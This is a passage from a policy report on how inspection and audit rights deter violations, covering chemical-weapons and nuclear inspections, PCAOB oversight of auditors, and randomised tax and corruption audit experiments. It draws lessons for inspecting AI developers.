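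Other members relied on new bodies rather than a challenge inspection. Masterson describes these bodies in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW that could name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia blocked the renewal of the investigation's mandate in 2017, so OPCW members voted the next year to create their own investigation team.

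These bodies could start from an attack that had already happened, so no government had to risk its reputation by claiming to know where a secret store was. But such an investigation mainly covers the place where people were harmed and may never reach the place where the weapon was made.

The Executive Council separately ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria that a team would inspect Barzah in ten days. Syria postponed the visit for security reasons and admitted the inspectors on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. They did not see every area. Neither that inspection nor the next, in November, found any of the chemicals listed in the convention. Five months later, the United States, Britain and France fired 76 missiles at Barzah, which they considered part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

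Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They suspected specific buildings, and Syria would have had about five days to prepare rather than five weeks. The inspectors might still have found nothing conclusive, because most of Syria's chemical attacks used chlorine, which also has many lawful uses.

### Does an unused right decay?

Asada explains how a right to inspect could deter violations without being used. If inspectors can go anywhere at short notice, a state will find it hard to hide a violation, and if it also expects sanctions when caught, it may decide not to cheat. He adds that inspections must really be possible at any time and have a real chance of detecting a violation. John Bolton, then a senior American official, likewise told a disarmament conference in January 2002 that challenge inspections deterred would-be violators.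 Even so, Asada considers their non-use one of the system's most serious problems.

The experts at Tucker's workshop agreed that the first request was "long overdue". Some officials and analysts feared that the right would lose its credibility, and so its power to deter, unless someone used it soon. They also thought that disuse makes the right harder to use, because the longer members wait, the more exceptional the first request will seem and the more people will expect it to expose a clear violation. Bertha made much the same argument almost two decades later. In the inspection game described earlier, this added difficulty raises c, the cost of an inspection, which raises the share of parties that violate.

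The workshop's participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. Some wanted members to make requests on weaker evidence, so that an inspection would no longer seem such a serious step. But they warned that an unfounded request could do as much harm as making no request at all. Masterson also wants members to set a precedent. She suggests that the lack of one may have led Syrian president Bashar al-Assad to think he could keep and use some chemical weapons at little risk. Two friendly governments could set a precedent by agreeing to challenge each other, but the convention bars unfounded requests.

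Proven violations count against the claim that the right to demand a challenge inspection deters just by existing. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Libya joined in 2004 and declared 23 tonnes of mustard agent, but Muammar Gaddafi's government did not declare hundreds of artillery shells filled with more of it. The government that replaced his declared the shells in 2011. Any member could have demanded an inspection in the meantime, but none did.

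It is less clear that using the right would have stopped Assad, because an inspection report is unlikely to deter a government that accepts the risk of air strikes. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 missiles at the air base it blamed for the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, a chlorine attack on Douma killed about 43 people, and OPCW investigators eventually attributed it to the Syrian air force.

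Some violations are also too small for this kind of inspection to detect. In 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. Asada reports that the convention's negotiators thought inspectors should be able to detect roughly one tonne. An assassin needs a tiny fraction of that and could keep it almost anywhere.

Most other members have no proven violation against them, but this is weak evidence of deterrence. Chemical weapons have limited military value, as Thakur points out in Thakur and Haru, so many governments may never have wanted them. But AI developers could gain a great deal by skipping tests or understating compute, so an audit right that seems to work for chemical weapons might fail to deter them.

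Iran and Syria are more revealing than the years without any accusation, because in both cases members had a reason to request an inspection and did not. A government considering a secret programme could infer that even a public accusation or a proven attack would not lead to an inspection. This supports the workshop's worry, though it suggests that failing to request an inspection when there is reason to weakens deterrence more than the passage of time alone.

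### Special inspections of nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar right but can start the process itself. States that have agreed to its full safeguards declare their nuclear material, and its inspectors routinely check the declared sites. If the information it receives is not enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection at other places. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and the agency's board reaffirmed that this right extended to undeclared sites. Romania, which had nothing to lose after its communist government fell, invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up experiments with plutonium.

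In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, and only about 90 grams. The International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

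The United States let the agency show US photographs to the board, accepting the kind of loss of secrecy that seems to have discouraged it in the Iranian case. The board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

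In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The United States considered military action but made a deal that October. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. It could put off settling the questions about its past production until work on the new reactors had made substantial progress. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003 with the reactors unfinished, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

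The IAEA had detected a false declaration by North Korea and rightly asked to look further, but it had no way to penalise a refusal. The 1994 Agreed Framework kept the country's reactor shut for about eight years, which arguing over two waste sites would probably not have achieved. But other governments could also see that a state had refused an inspection and been offered reactors and fuel.

The IAEA has been cautious about using the right since then. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the agency later concluded was very likely a reactor. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused them further access. The agency did not formally demand a special inspection. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the council took no action.

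#### Making wider access routine

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access without a formal dispute. A state that adopts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make certain equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples, which may reveal undeclared work.

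More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. Inspectors can ask to see a building under one as an ordinary procedure, without accusing anyone, so the request is easier on both sides than a special inspection would be. A refusal also stands out more when inspectors make similar visits in many other countries. A regulator of AI developers could get some of the same benefits by visiting every developer from time to time, whether or not it suspects them.

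States choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, and those with the most to hide may stay out. North Korea never brought one into force. Iran applied its protocol without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021. When a state will not accept routine access, an inspectorate still needs a right to investigate suspicions and a penalty for refusal.

### What a refusal reveals, and when it is punished

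The experts at Tucker's workshop thought a state with filled chemical munitions at a site would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors in, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. A developer facing the European Commission's fines might refuse for the same reason.

A refusal doesn't prove a violation, because states can have other reasons to refuse. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, yet searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpile of banned weapons. It may have wanted to protect its leaders, its military secrets or a reputation for being dangerous. Suppose half of suspected states are violators and all of them refuse. The chance that a refusing state is a violator is then 83% if one in five innocent states also refuses, and 67% if half of them do.

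Managed access lets an innocent state protect its secrets while admitting inspectors, so a state that rejects even a supervised visit, with its papers removed and its equipment covered, has fewer innocent explanations for refusing. Likewise, an AI developer that refused an inspection on a sealed computer at its own premises could not plausibly give trade secrets as its main reason.

Punishment has depended mostly on whether powerful states were willing to act. In December 1998, after Iraq's obstruction forced the inspectors to leave, the United States and Britain bombed it. Zanders and colleagues note that the attack deepened divisions in the Security Council. Iraq did not readmit inspectors until November 2002, under threat of "serious consequences", and was invaded four months later anyway. That gave other governments little reason to think late cooperation would protect them.

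Syria's punishment was slow. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to account for its whole stockpile. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 members suspended its right to vote. Russia's veto blocked any stronger penalty at the Security Council. Inspectors got much freer access only after Assad's government fell in December 2024, more than eleven years after Syria joined the convention.

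Refusal did not trigger a fixed, automatic penalty in any of these cases, so each government could hope that its allies would protect it or that its opponents would disagree among themselves. BIS's 60-day deadlines for blocked chip inspections are more predictable on paper. Keeping an AI model off the market until inspectors have examined it, as suggested earlier, would go further, because each day of delay would hurt the developer without anyone having to vote for a punishment.

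## Access to inspect foreign auditors of US-listed companies

Governments have also refused inspections of auditors, which let researchers compare auditors that inspectors could reach with similar ones they could not. Every company listed on an American stock exchange needs an accounting firm to audit its accounts. After frauds at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these firms. It must inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors interview staff and read the firm's working papers for a selection of its audits, chosen partly by risk and partly at random.

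The duty extends to foreign auditors, whom the PCAOB began inspecting in 2005. *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality* (Song, 2012) reports that China and several European countries kept PCAOB inspectors out, citing conflicts with their own laws and national sovereignty. A Canadian auditor with US-listed clients therefore had to expect an inspection, while a Chinese auditor with such clients did not. Governments made this decision, so an auditor could not escape inspection just by being careless or dishonest.

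Even with access, the PCAOB reviews only a fraction of a firm's work. If a foreign firm has 30 US-listed clients and inspectors review five of its audits every three years (invented figures), any one audit has about a 5.6% chance of inspection in a given year.

### What access changed

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the audit quality of foreign companies listed in the US according to whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors. Auditors it could inspect issued more "going concern" opinions, which warn that a client may not survive the next year. They also reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a client's financial controls. Their clients did less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better.

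Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before the inspections began, so a lasting national difference, such as a more cautious business culture, is unlikely to explain the result. Access had a positive effect whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

More warnings do not always mean better audits, however, because an auditor worried about inspectors may also warn about healthy companies. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* reports that banks' estimates of their losses on bad loans became more conservative but less accurate when there were more inspection findings about such estimates. The fall in earnings management is therefore an important part of Lamoreaux's evidence, because more cautious audit opinions would not directly cause it.

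*Foreign Operations and Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations* (Chang, Fan and Hong, 2020) uses 9,352 annual observations, from 2006 to 2014, of American companies whose main auditors rely on other auditors to check foreign subsidiaries. Moving from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest, ranked by the share of their foreign countries that barred the PCAOB, raised the chance that a company later had to correct its accounts by 0.92 percentage points, or about 8% of the average rate. This effect is modest, but it may understate the difference in errors, because somebody has to find an error before a company corrects it, and errors may stay hidden for longer where inspectors cannot go.

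### Threat or visit?

Lamoreaux's comparison measures access, which *Blind Spots*, an earlier conference paper on the same question, calls "akin to the threat of inspection". But the PCAOB was also carrying out inspections, so auditors may have improved because they feared a visit or because inspectors had visited and shown them their mistakes. The comparison does not separate these effects, so it is not a clean test of an unexercised audit right.

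Other findings are mixed on whether the threat of inspection explains the improvement. Chang and colleagues cite research in which foreign auditors' work also improved for clients listed only at home. The PCAOB had no right to inspect those audits, so the auditors had probably changed their methods across the whole firm. The study of loan losses, however, found no response in audits of private companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect, and that is consistent with auditors responding to the threat.

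*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) describes research that comes closer to isolating deterrence. After the PCAOB punished one office of a large audit firm, the firm's other offices improved their audits. Small firms improved theirs after the PCAOB punished a local competitor. These improvements suggest deterrence because the auditors had not been punished themselves, though the news may also have taught them what inspectors look for.

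Liu and Matsuno propose to separate the deterrent effect of a possible finding now from that of closer scrutiny later. In an invented example, careful work costs an audit firm an extra $1.1 million a year and cuts its chance of a deficiency from 60% to 20%. Inspectors detect a deficiency 25% of the time if the firm's record is clean, but always if their last inspection found one. Each finding costs the firm $10 million. For a firm with a clean record, careful work cuts the chance of a finding from 15% to 5%, which saves $1 million on average, less than the work costs. But a finding would also bring closer scrutiny the next year, at a further cost of $1.6 million. This raises the average saving to $1.16 million, which is more than careful work costs, so the firm does it. Liu and Matsuno had yet to estimate their model, but an AI regulator could also inspect developers more closely after a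 finding to get more deterrence from a few inspectors.

### Before and after an inspection

Song also compared the clients of foreign auditors before and after the auditors' first inspections, using 174 first-time inspection reports. Companies' accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, fell after inspections, which suggests less manipulation. Share prices also tracked the accounts more closely. Going concern opinions became more common in only one of the two samples of struggling companies. The gains were concentrated among clients of the largest audit networks, in common-law countries, and where the PCAOB inspected jointly with a local authority.

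A before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same years. For instance, the European Union required listed companies to adopt international accounting standards in 2005, the year foreign inspections began. The financial crisis that followed also gave auditors reasons to be careful.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, addressed this problem using the staggered start of US inspections. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to unexpected profits, on the theory that investors react more to figures they trust. The reaction grew after the PCAOB inspected a company's auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley's tighter rules on companies' financial controls could also have increased trust, but the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from a central part of those rules. This is good evidence that inspections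 increased trust, though trust can rise without accounts becoming more accurate. Two of the three researchers had ties to the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and one as an adviser.

The evidence on American audits is more mixed. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Defond and Lennox noted that earlier research generally found little sign of improvement. In their own study, auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' financial controls after inspectors criticised more of their audits of those controls.

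Inspection can also reward good auditors. Shroff found in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* that when a foreign auditor received a report without deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets. The effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors. An honest AI developer might likewise welcome an inspection if customers or insurers valued the result.

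### China and the price of refusal

For years, China could refuse inspections with few consequences. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, took action against Deloitte's Shanghai firm for withholding papers about a client suspected of fraud. Chinese auditors argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over such papers. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks settled with the SEC for $500,000 each. The affiliates' clients kept their American listings, and the PCAOB still could not inspect the auditors.

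In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, originally required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

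In December 2021 the PCAOB declared that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its inspections, which started the period after which the affected companies could be banned from trading in the US. In August 2022 Chinese authorities agreed that the PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview audit staff. More than 30 PCAOB employees then spent nine weeks inspecting two firms in Hong Kong. The PCAOB withdrew its declaration in December 2022.

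In results published in May 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still be accurate. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. Across all the firms it inspected in 2023, the PCAOB reported such deficiencies in 46% of audits. At that rate, the chance of finding them in at least seven of eight audits would be about 2%.

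The threat of delisting very probably persuaded China to allow inspections, since it had resisted them for more than a decade and agreed to them less than two years after the Act. Delisting would have applied after a set number of years and, unlike the penalties for refusing arms-control inspections, did not require a vote by China's allies or opponents. It would have affected Chinese companies that wanted American investors, which gave their government a reason to negotiate. The delay also allowed time for a deal, whereas an immediate ban would have hurt American shareholders before China could respond.

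But companies could also avoid inspection by leaving. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Penalties for refusing inspection may therefore drive away some of the companies that inspectors most want to examine. An AI developer could similarly withdraw its models from a country, which would protect customers there, but the country's inspectors would learn nothing about the developer.

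### Better audits or weaker inspectors?

In August 2026 the PCAOB published unusually good results for the largest American audit firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
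| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) questions whether audits could have improved so quickly. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. The Trump administration's SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The board had also dated its reports on the Big Four over nine weeks, whereas the year before they all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation. Bloomberg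 Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB's fines also fell by half in 2025.

The timing suggests that the new board did not produce most of the fall. The acting chair had already announced lower preliminary rates in September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the new chair took office only in February 2026. In December 2025, the press reported that EY's rate was expected to be 9% or less, or about six of 64 audits. The PCAOB criticised three in its final report. If the press reports were right, the new board could have removed about three findings against EY, a small part of the drop from 28%. Inspectors might still have become more lenient earlier, while the PCAOB was under political pressure.

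In Liu and Matsuno's model, the published deficiency rate is the share of audits that are deficient multiplied by the chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency, so the rate alone cannot settle the dispute. If 40% of audits are deficient and inspectors report half of those, the published rate is 20%. It would fall to 8% if only 16% of audits were deficient, or if inspectors reported only a fifth of the deficiencies. A change in which audits inspectors select could also lower the rate.

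An earlier steep drop is just as ambiguous. PwC's deficiency rate fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. By 2023, under a stricter board, it had risen to 18%.

Some of the improvement in 2025 is probably real, since deficiency rates had already been falling under the previous board and fell at all six firms. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reported in October that the PCAOB's staff had also found improvement across a broad range of firms. But this is not an independent check, because the staff did the inspections themselves. A separate team could re-inspect some of the same audits without knowing the original results. The PCAOB could also publish how many findings it dropped between each draft and the final report, though Congress might first have to relax the secrecy rules.

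The PCAOB's new board plans to focus on firms' systems of quality control rather than on individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That could uncover the causes of bad audits. But the PCAOB can publish criticisms of quality control only if a firm fails to address them within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). Outsiders could lose much of the evidence they now use to judge the firms and their inspectors.

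### What AI inspectors could copy

The PCAOB inspects auditors whose clients choose and pay them, and AI developers in Illinois also choose and pay their auditors. A public body could read the AI auditors' working papers and punish careless work, which would take fewer specialists than examining every developer directly. It would need secure funding and a way to test its own inspectors, or developers could benefit from the leniency that critics suspect at the PCAOB.

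PCAOB inspectors can compare an auditor's work with detailed accounting and auditing rules, but AI safety still has no settled rules of this kind for inspectors to apply. AI auditors could therefore dismiss many criticisms as differences of opinion, and a falling deficiency rate would be even weaker evidence of better audits than it is in accounting.

The loan-loss findings are also a warning for AI, because a developer's estimate of a model's risk is a similar judgement. Under pressure from inspectors, developers might exaggerate every risk to protect themselves, which would make the dangerous models harder to identify. Inspectors could discourage this by checking later whether the estimates were accurate and criticising overestimates as well as underestimates.

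AI developers can also move work across borders, like the multinationals in Chang and colleagues' study. A developer might train a model in a country that bars foreign inspectors and then declare the compute figure in Europe. The Chinese case suggests that regulators could set a deadline for access and close the market to the model if inspectors still cannot check the figure. The US could make such a threat because Chinese companies valued access to its investors, but a country with few AI customers would have much less bargaining power.

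## Field experiments on tax, village and pollution audits

Governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, so those auditors may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Experiments largely avoid this problem. If a tax authority draws lots to decide which taxpayers to warn of an audit, any later difference between the two groups comes from the warning or from chance.

Tax authorities have run experiments of this kind in Minnesota (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*), Denmark (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*) and Uruguay (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019, *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*).

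| Experiment | Who got a letter | What the letter told them | Audits that followed | Results cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1995 | 1,724 taxpayers | The state will closely examine your return | All recipients | One tax year |
| Denmark, 2008 | Two-thirds of the employees in the sample | The chance of an audit is 50%, or 100% | Half of recipients, or all | One filing season |
| Uruguay, 2015, statistics letter | 10,272 firms | Between 2% and 25% of firms like yours face an audit within three years | Ordinary audits only | Two years |
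| Uruguay, 2015, threat letter | 4,048 high-risk firms | The chance of an audit next year is 25%, or 50% | The stated share | Two years |

In Minnesota and Denmark, people filed their returns before the promised audits began, so the results show the effect of the threat alone. But the authorities intended to carry out the audits, so these experiments don't test an empty threat. The Uruguayan statistics letter comes closest to testing an unused audit right, because it only described the usual odds of an audit, and nearly nine in ten recipients could expect none in the next three years.

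### Minnesota and the wealthy exception

Among Minnesotans with incomes up to $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, the letter raised reported income by $1,131 and state tax by $87 compared with a control group that received nothing. The sample contained too many poor and self-employed people, and after correcting for this, Coleman estimates the increases at $573 and $41. The corrected tax increase is not statistically significant, but the balance people owed when they filed, a more precise measure, rose by a statistically significant $51.

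People who could hide income more easily responded more. Those with business or farm income who also paid tax in quarterly instalments paid $186 more, almost 10% of their tax bill, while everyone else paid $36 more. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod also found a much stronger effect among those with more opportunity to evade in their own analysis of the experiment, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*.

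Among taxpayers with incomes above $100,000, the letter seems to have backfired, though the evidence is weak. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) report in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* that these taxpayers' declared income fell sharply relative to the control group. But high incomes vary so much from year to year that Coleman found no significant change in the average, and Kleven and colleagues describe the fall as statistically insignificant. A test that ranks taxpayers, and so gives less weight to extreme cases, did find a modest decline.

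Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. In an invented example, a taxpayer owes $100,000 and expects to settle with the auditor halfway between that sum and the amount declared. Declaring $90,000 leads to a bill of $95,000, while declaring $70,000 leads to a bill of $85,000. In a normal year, the risk of attracting an audit is a reason not to declare too little. The letter may have removed that reason by announcing that the audit would happen anyway.

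There are more innocent explanations too. A taxpayer who goes through the year's papers with an accountant before an audit may find deductions she had missed. Wealthy recipients were also more likely to declare extra items of taxable income, such as interest on other states' bonds (21%, compared with 13% of the control group).

### Income that somebody else reports

Danish employers, banks and pension funds report to the tax authority what they have paid each person. The authority sends taxpayers a return with these figures already filled in. Anyone who lowers the salary figure creates a mismatch that a computer can find without an audit.

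In 2007, Danish inspectors audited half of a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers without warning and left the other half alone. They found that people had failed to declare 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but 37% of the income that only the taxpayer was responsible for reporting. This self-reported income made up about 5% of all income but 87% of the evasion that inspectors detected, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. The true gap is probably wider, since income that nobody else has recorded is the hardest for an inspector to trace.

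Danes pay most of their tax even though audits are rare. The chance of detecting evasion on a salary is close to 100% with or without an audit, so this compliance isn't necessarily due to unusual honesty or fear of inspectors. Kleven and colleagues conclude that tax authorities would do better to spend money on third-party reporting than on traditional audits of self-reported income.

The 2008 threat letters went only to employees, who have little self-reported income. Without a letter, 13.4% of employees changed something on their pre-filled return. The letters raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra changes increased taxable income. Letters saying an audit was certain had about twice the effect of letters giving a 50% chance, much as the deterrence condition predicts. Kleven and colleagues counted the people who changed their returns, because the sums involved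 varied too much for a reliable estimate.

#### What people learn from an audit

In the Danish experiment, audits also raised the income people reported the next year. People audited in 2007 reported on average 2,554 kroner (about $490) more net income in 2008 than those not audited, equal to 45% of what the audits had uncovered. Self-reported income accounted for 91% of this increase.

Danish inspectors contacted a taxpayer only if they thought they had found something, so most people who knew they had been audited also knew that the audit had succeeded. An unsuccessful audit can instead teach people how much they can get away with. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied the share of hidden income that audits uncovered in a laboratory game. Audits that found most of it made players more honest afterwards, while ineffective audits made them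 less honest. Laboratory players risk only small sums, but the result suggests that sending inspectors before they have the tools to find anything could make compliance worse.

### Do firms respond to the odds or to the word "audit"?

Bergolo and colleagues studied value-added tax in Uruguay, where paper invoices were the only third-party record and officials could check them only in an audit. Every firm in the main experiment got a letter from the tax authority, so getting a letter could not in itself explain the results. Some letters contained only routine information. Others added statistics on audits and penalties, a warning that evasion doubles the chance of an audit, or a list of the schools and police cars that less evasion would pay for.

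Over the next 12 months, firms that received the audit statistics paid 7.0% more value-added tax than firms that received the routine letter, or roughly $450 each. Their payments of other taxes also rose, by 8.6%, so they did not offset the increase by paying less of those. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The warning about evasion raised payments by 7.1% in the first year. The letter about schools and police cars raised them by 5.1%, but that effect was gone by the second year.

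To test whether firms took the probability of an audit into account, the researchers needed to give similar firms different probabilities without lying to any of them. For each letter, they drew a new random sample of 50 comparable firms and quoted the audit rate in that sample. Because the samples differed by chance, one firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8% while a similar firm read 15%.

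The size of the stated audit probability made no detectable difference to payments. Each additional percentage point changed them by an estimated −0.06%, and the margin of error excluded an increase of more than about 0.4%. A standard model in which a firm weighs the penalty against the gain from evasion, adjusted to fit Uruguay's evasion rate, predicted an increase of 4.5%.

The results of the threat letters to high-risk firms are less conclusive. Firms facing a 50% chance of an audit were estimated to pay about 5% more than firms facing a 25% chance. This difference is nearly as large as the whole effect of the statistics letter, but it is not statistically significant and the margin of error is wide. The result is therefore compatible with the Danish finding that an audit that is certain has more effect than one that is only possible.

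In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no audit statistics guessed that their chance of an audit within three years was 40.7%, about three and a half times the true average of 11.7%. Firms that had received the statistics guessed 35.2%. The letter had apparently lowered the perceived risk and still raised payments. Bergolo and colleagues think that it worked as a scarecrow does, by frightening people who don't calculate the danger. The comparison uses only about 500 firms' answers, so the exact figures matter less than the large overestimate.

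Small Uruguayan firms clearly overestimated their risk of being audited, which is a reason for an authority to keep its inspection rate secret. But telling them the true odds worked as well as a warning that gave no audit rate, so an authority that publishes a modest rate may lose little deterrence, at least with small firms.

#### How long a threat lasts

Bergolo and colleagues note that in a similar experiment in Chile, the effect of an audit warning had largely disappeared by the 18th month. Carrying out the audit doesn't necessarily make the effect last longer. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned taxpayers with large self-reported deductions either to an audit by correspondence or to a letter asking them to reconsider their claims. Both reduced deductions in that year and the next. The audit cost about five times as much as the letter and reduced deductions five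 times as much, so the two were about equally cost-effective.

People who have ignored several yearly letters from an authority without consequences will probably not take the next one seriously, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test that.

### Audits that officials knew were coming

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested a much larger change in audit risk in a study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly check theirs.

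Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. He had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with the village's accounts. In villages with the normal audit risk, about 28% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced that share by eight percentage points.

That is a substantial reduction, but about a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where the inspection probability, q, was 100%. Auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which seldom proved theft. In terms of the deterrence condition, the detection probability and the penalty were too low for even certain inspection to stop the theft.

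#### Being audited and watching others

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of legal action against local officials by 20%. They attribute most of the fall to fear of legal and other consequences besides losing elections. They also found signs that corruption fell when auditors visited neighbouring municipalities, mainly where local media could spread the news.

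Every eligible mayor knew that the lottery might send auditors. If that knowledge reduced corruption in both groups, the 8% figure leaves out that reduction, because it measures only the difference between the groups.

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of the threat of an audit. The Brazilian government temporarily raised the yearly audit risk of randomly chosen municipalities by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a large effect for a threat that would never be carried out in most of these municipalities. But the quality of local health care, which is harder to judge from documents, did not improve.

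The US Internal Revenue Service ran an experiment on firms that seemed likely to fall behind with payroll taxes. *Heard It Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2020) reports that firms visited by an officer paid much more tax. Other clients of the same tax preparers also paid slightly more, which suggests that the preparers passed on the news. Letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them and none on anyone else. Visits therefore seem better than letters at deterring firms that only hear about them.

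#### Where the cheating went

Some violators switched to practices the auditors did not examine. When Indonesian villages expected an audit, officials' relatives became more likely to get jobs on the road project, which an auditor looking for missing money would not detect. Subsidiaries of the American firms that officers visited paid slightly less tax.

In Chile, auditors had more rules to check when a public body bought something by auction than when it bought directly from a supplier. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2017), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that after an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and made more direct purchases, which are less open to competition. They may have learned that auctions led to more criticism, so the shift is not necessarily a sign of corruption.

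Third-party records can have the same effect. Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose declared sales were lower than other sources showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) tracked the firms' responses, though not in a randomised experiment. The firms raised their declared sales, often to exactly the figure in the letter. But they also raised their declared costs, which the authority could not check as easily, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales, so it collected very little extra tax.

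In Uruguay, by contrast, payments of all the main taxes rose, possibly because the letters there warned of an audit in general, while the Ecuadorian letters showed firms which figure the authority could verify.

### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. At about half of them, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also repeated ("back-checked") a random sample of these auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

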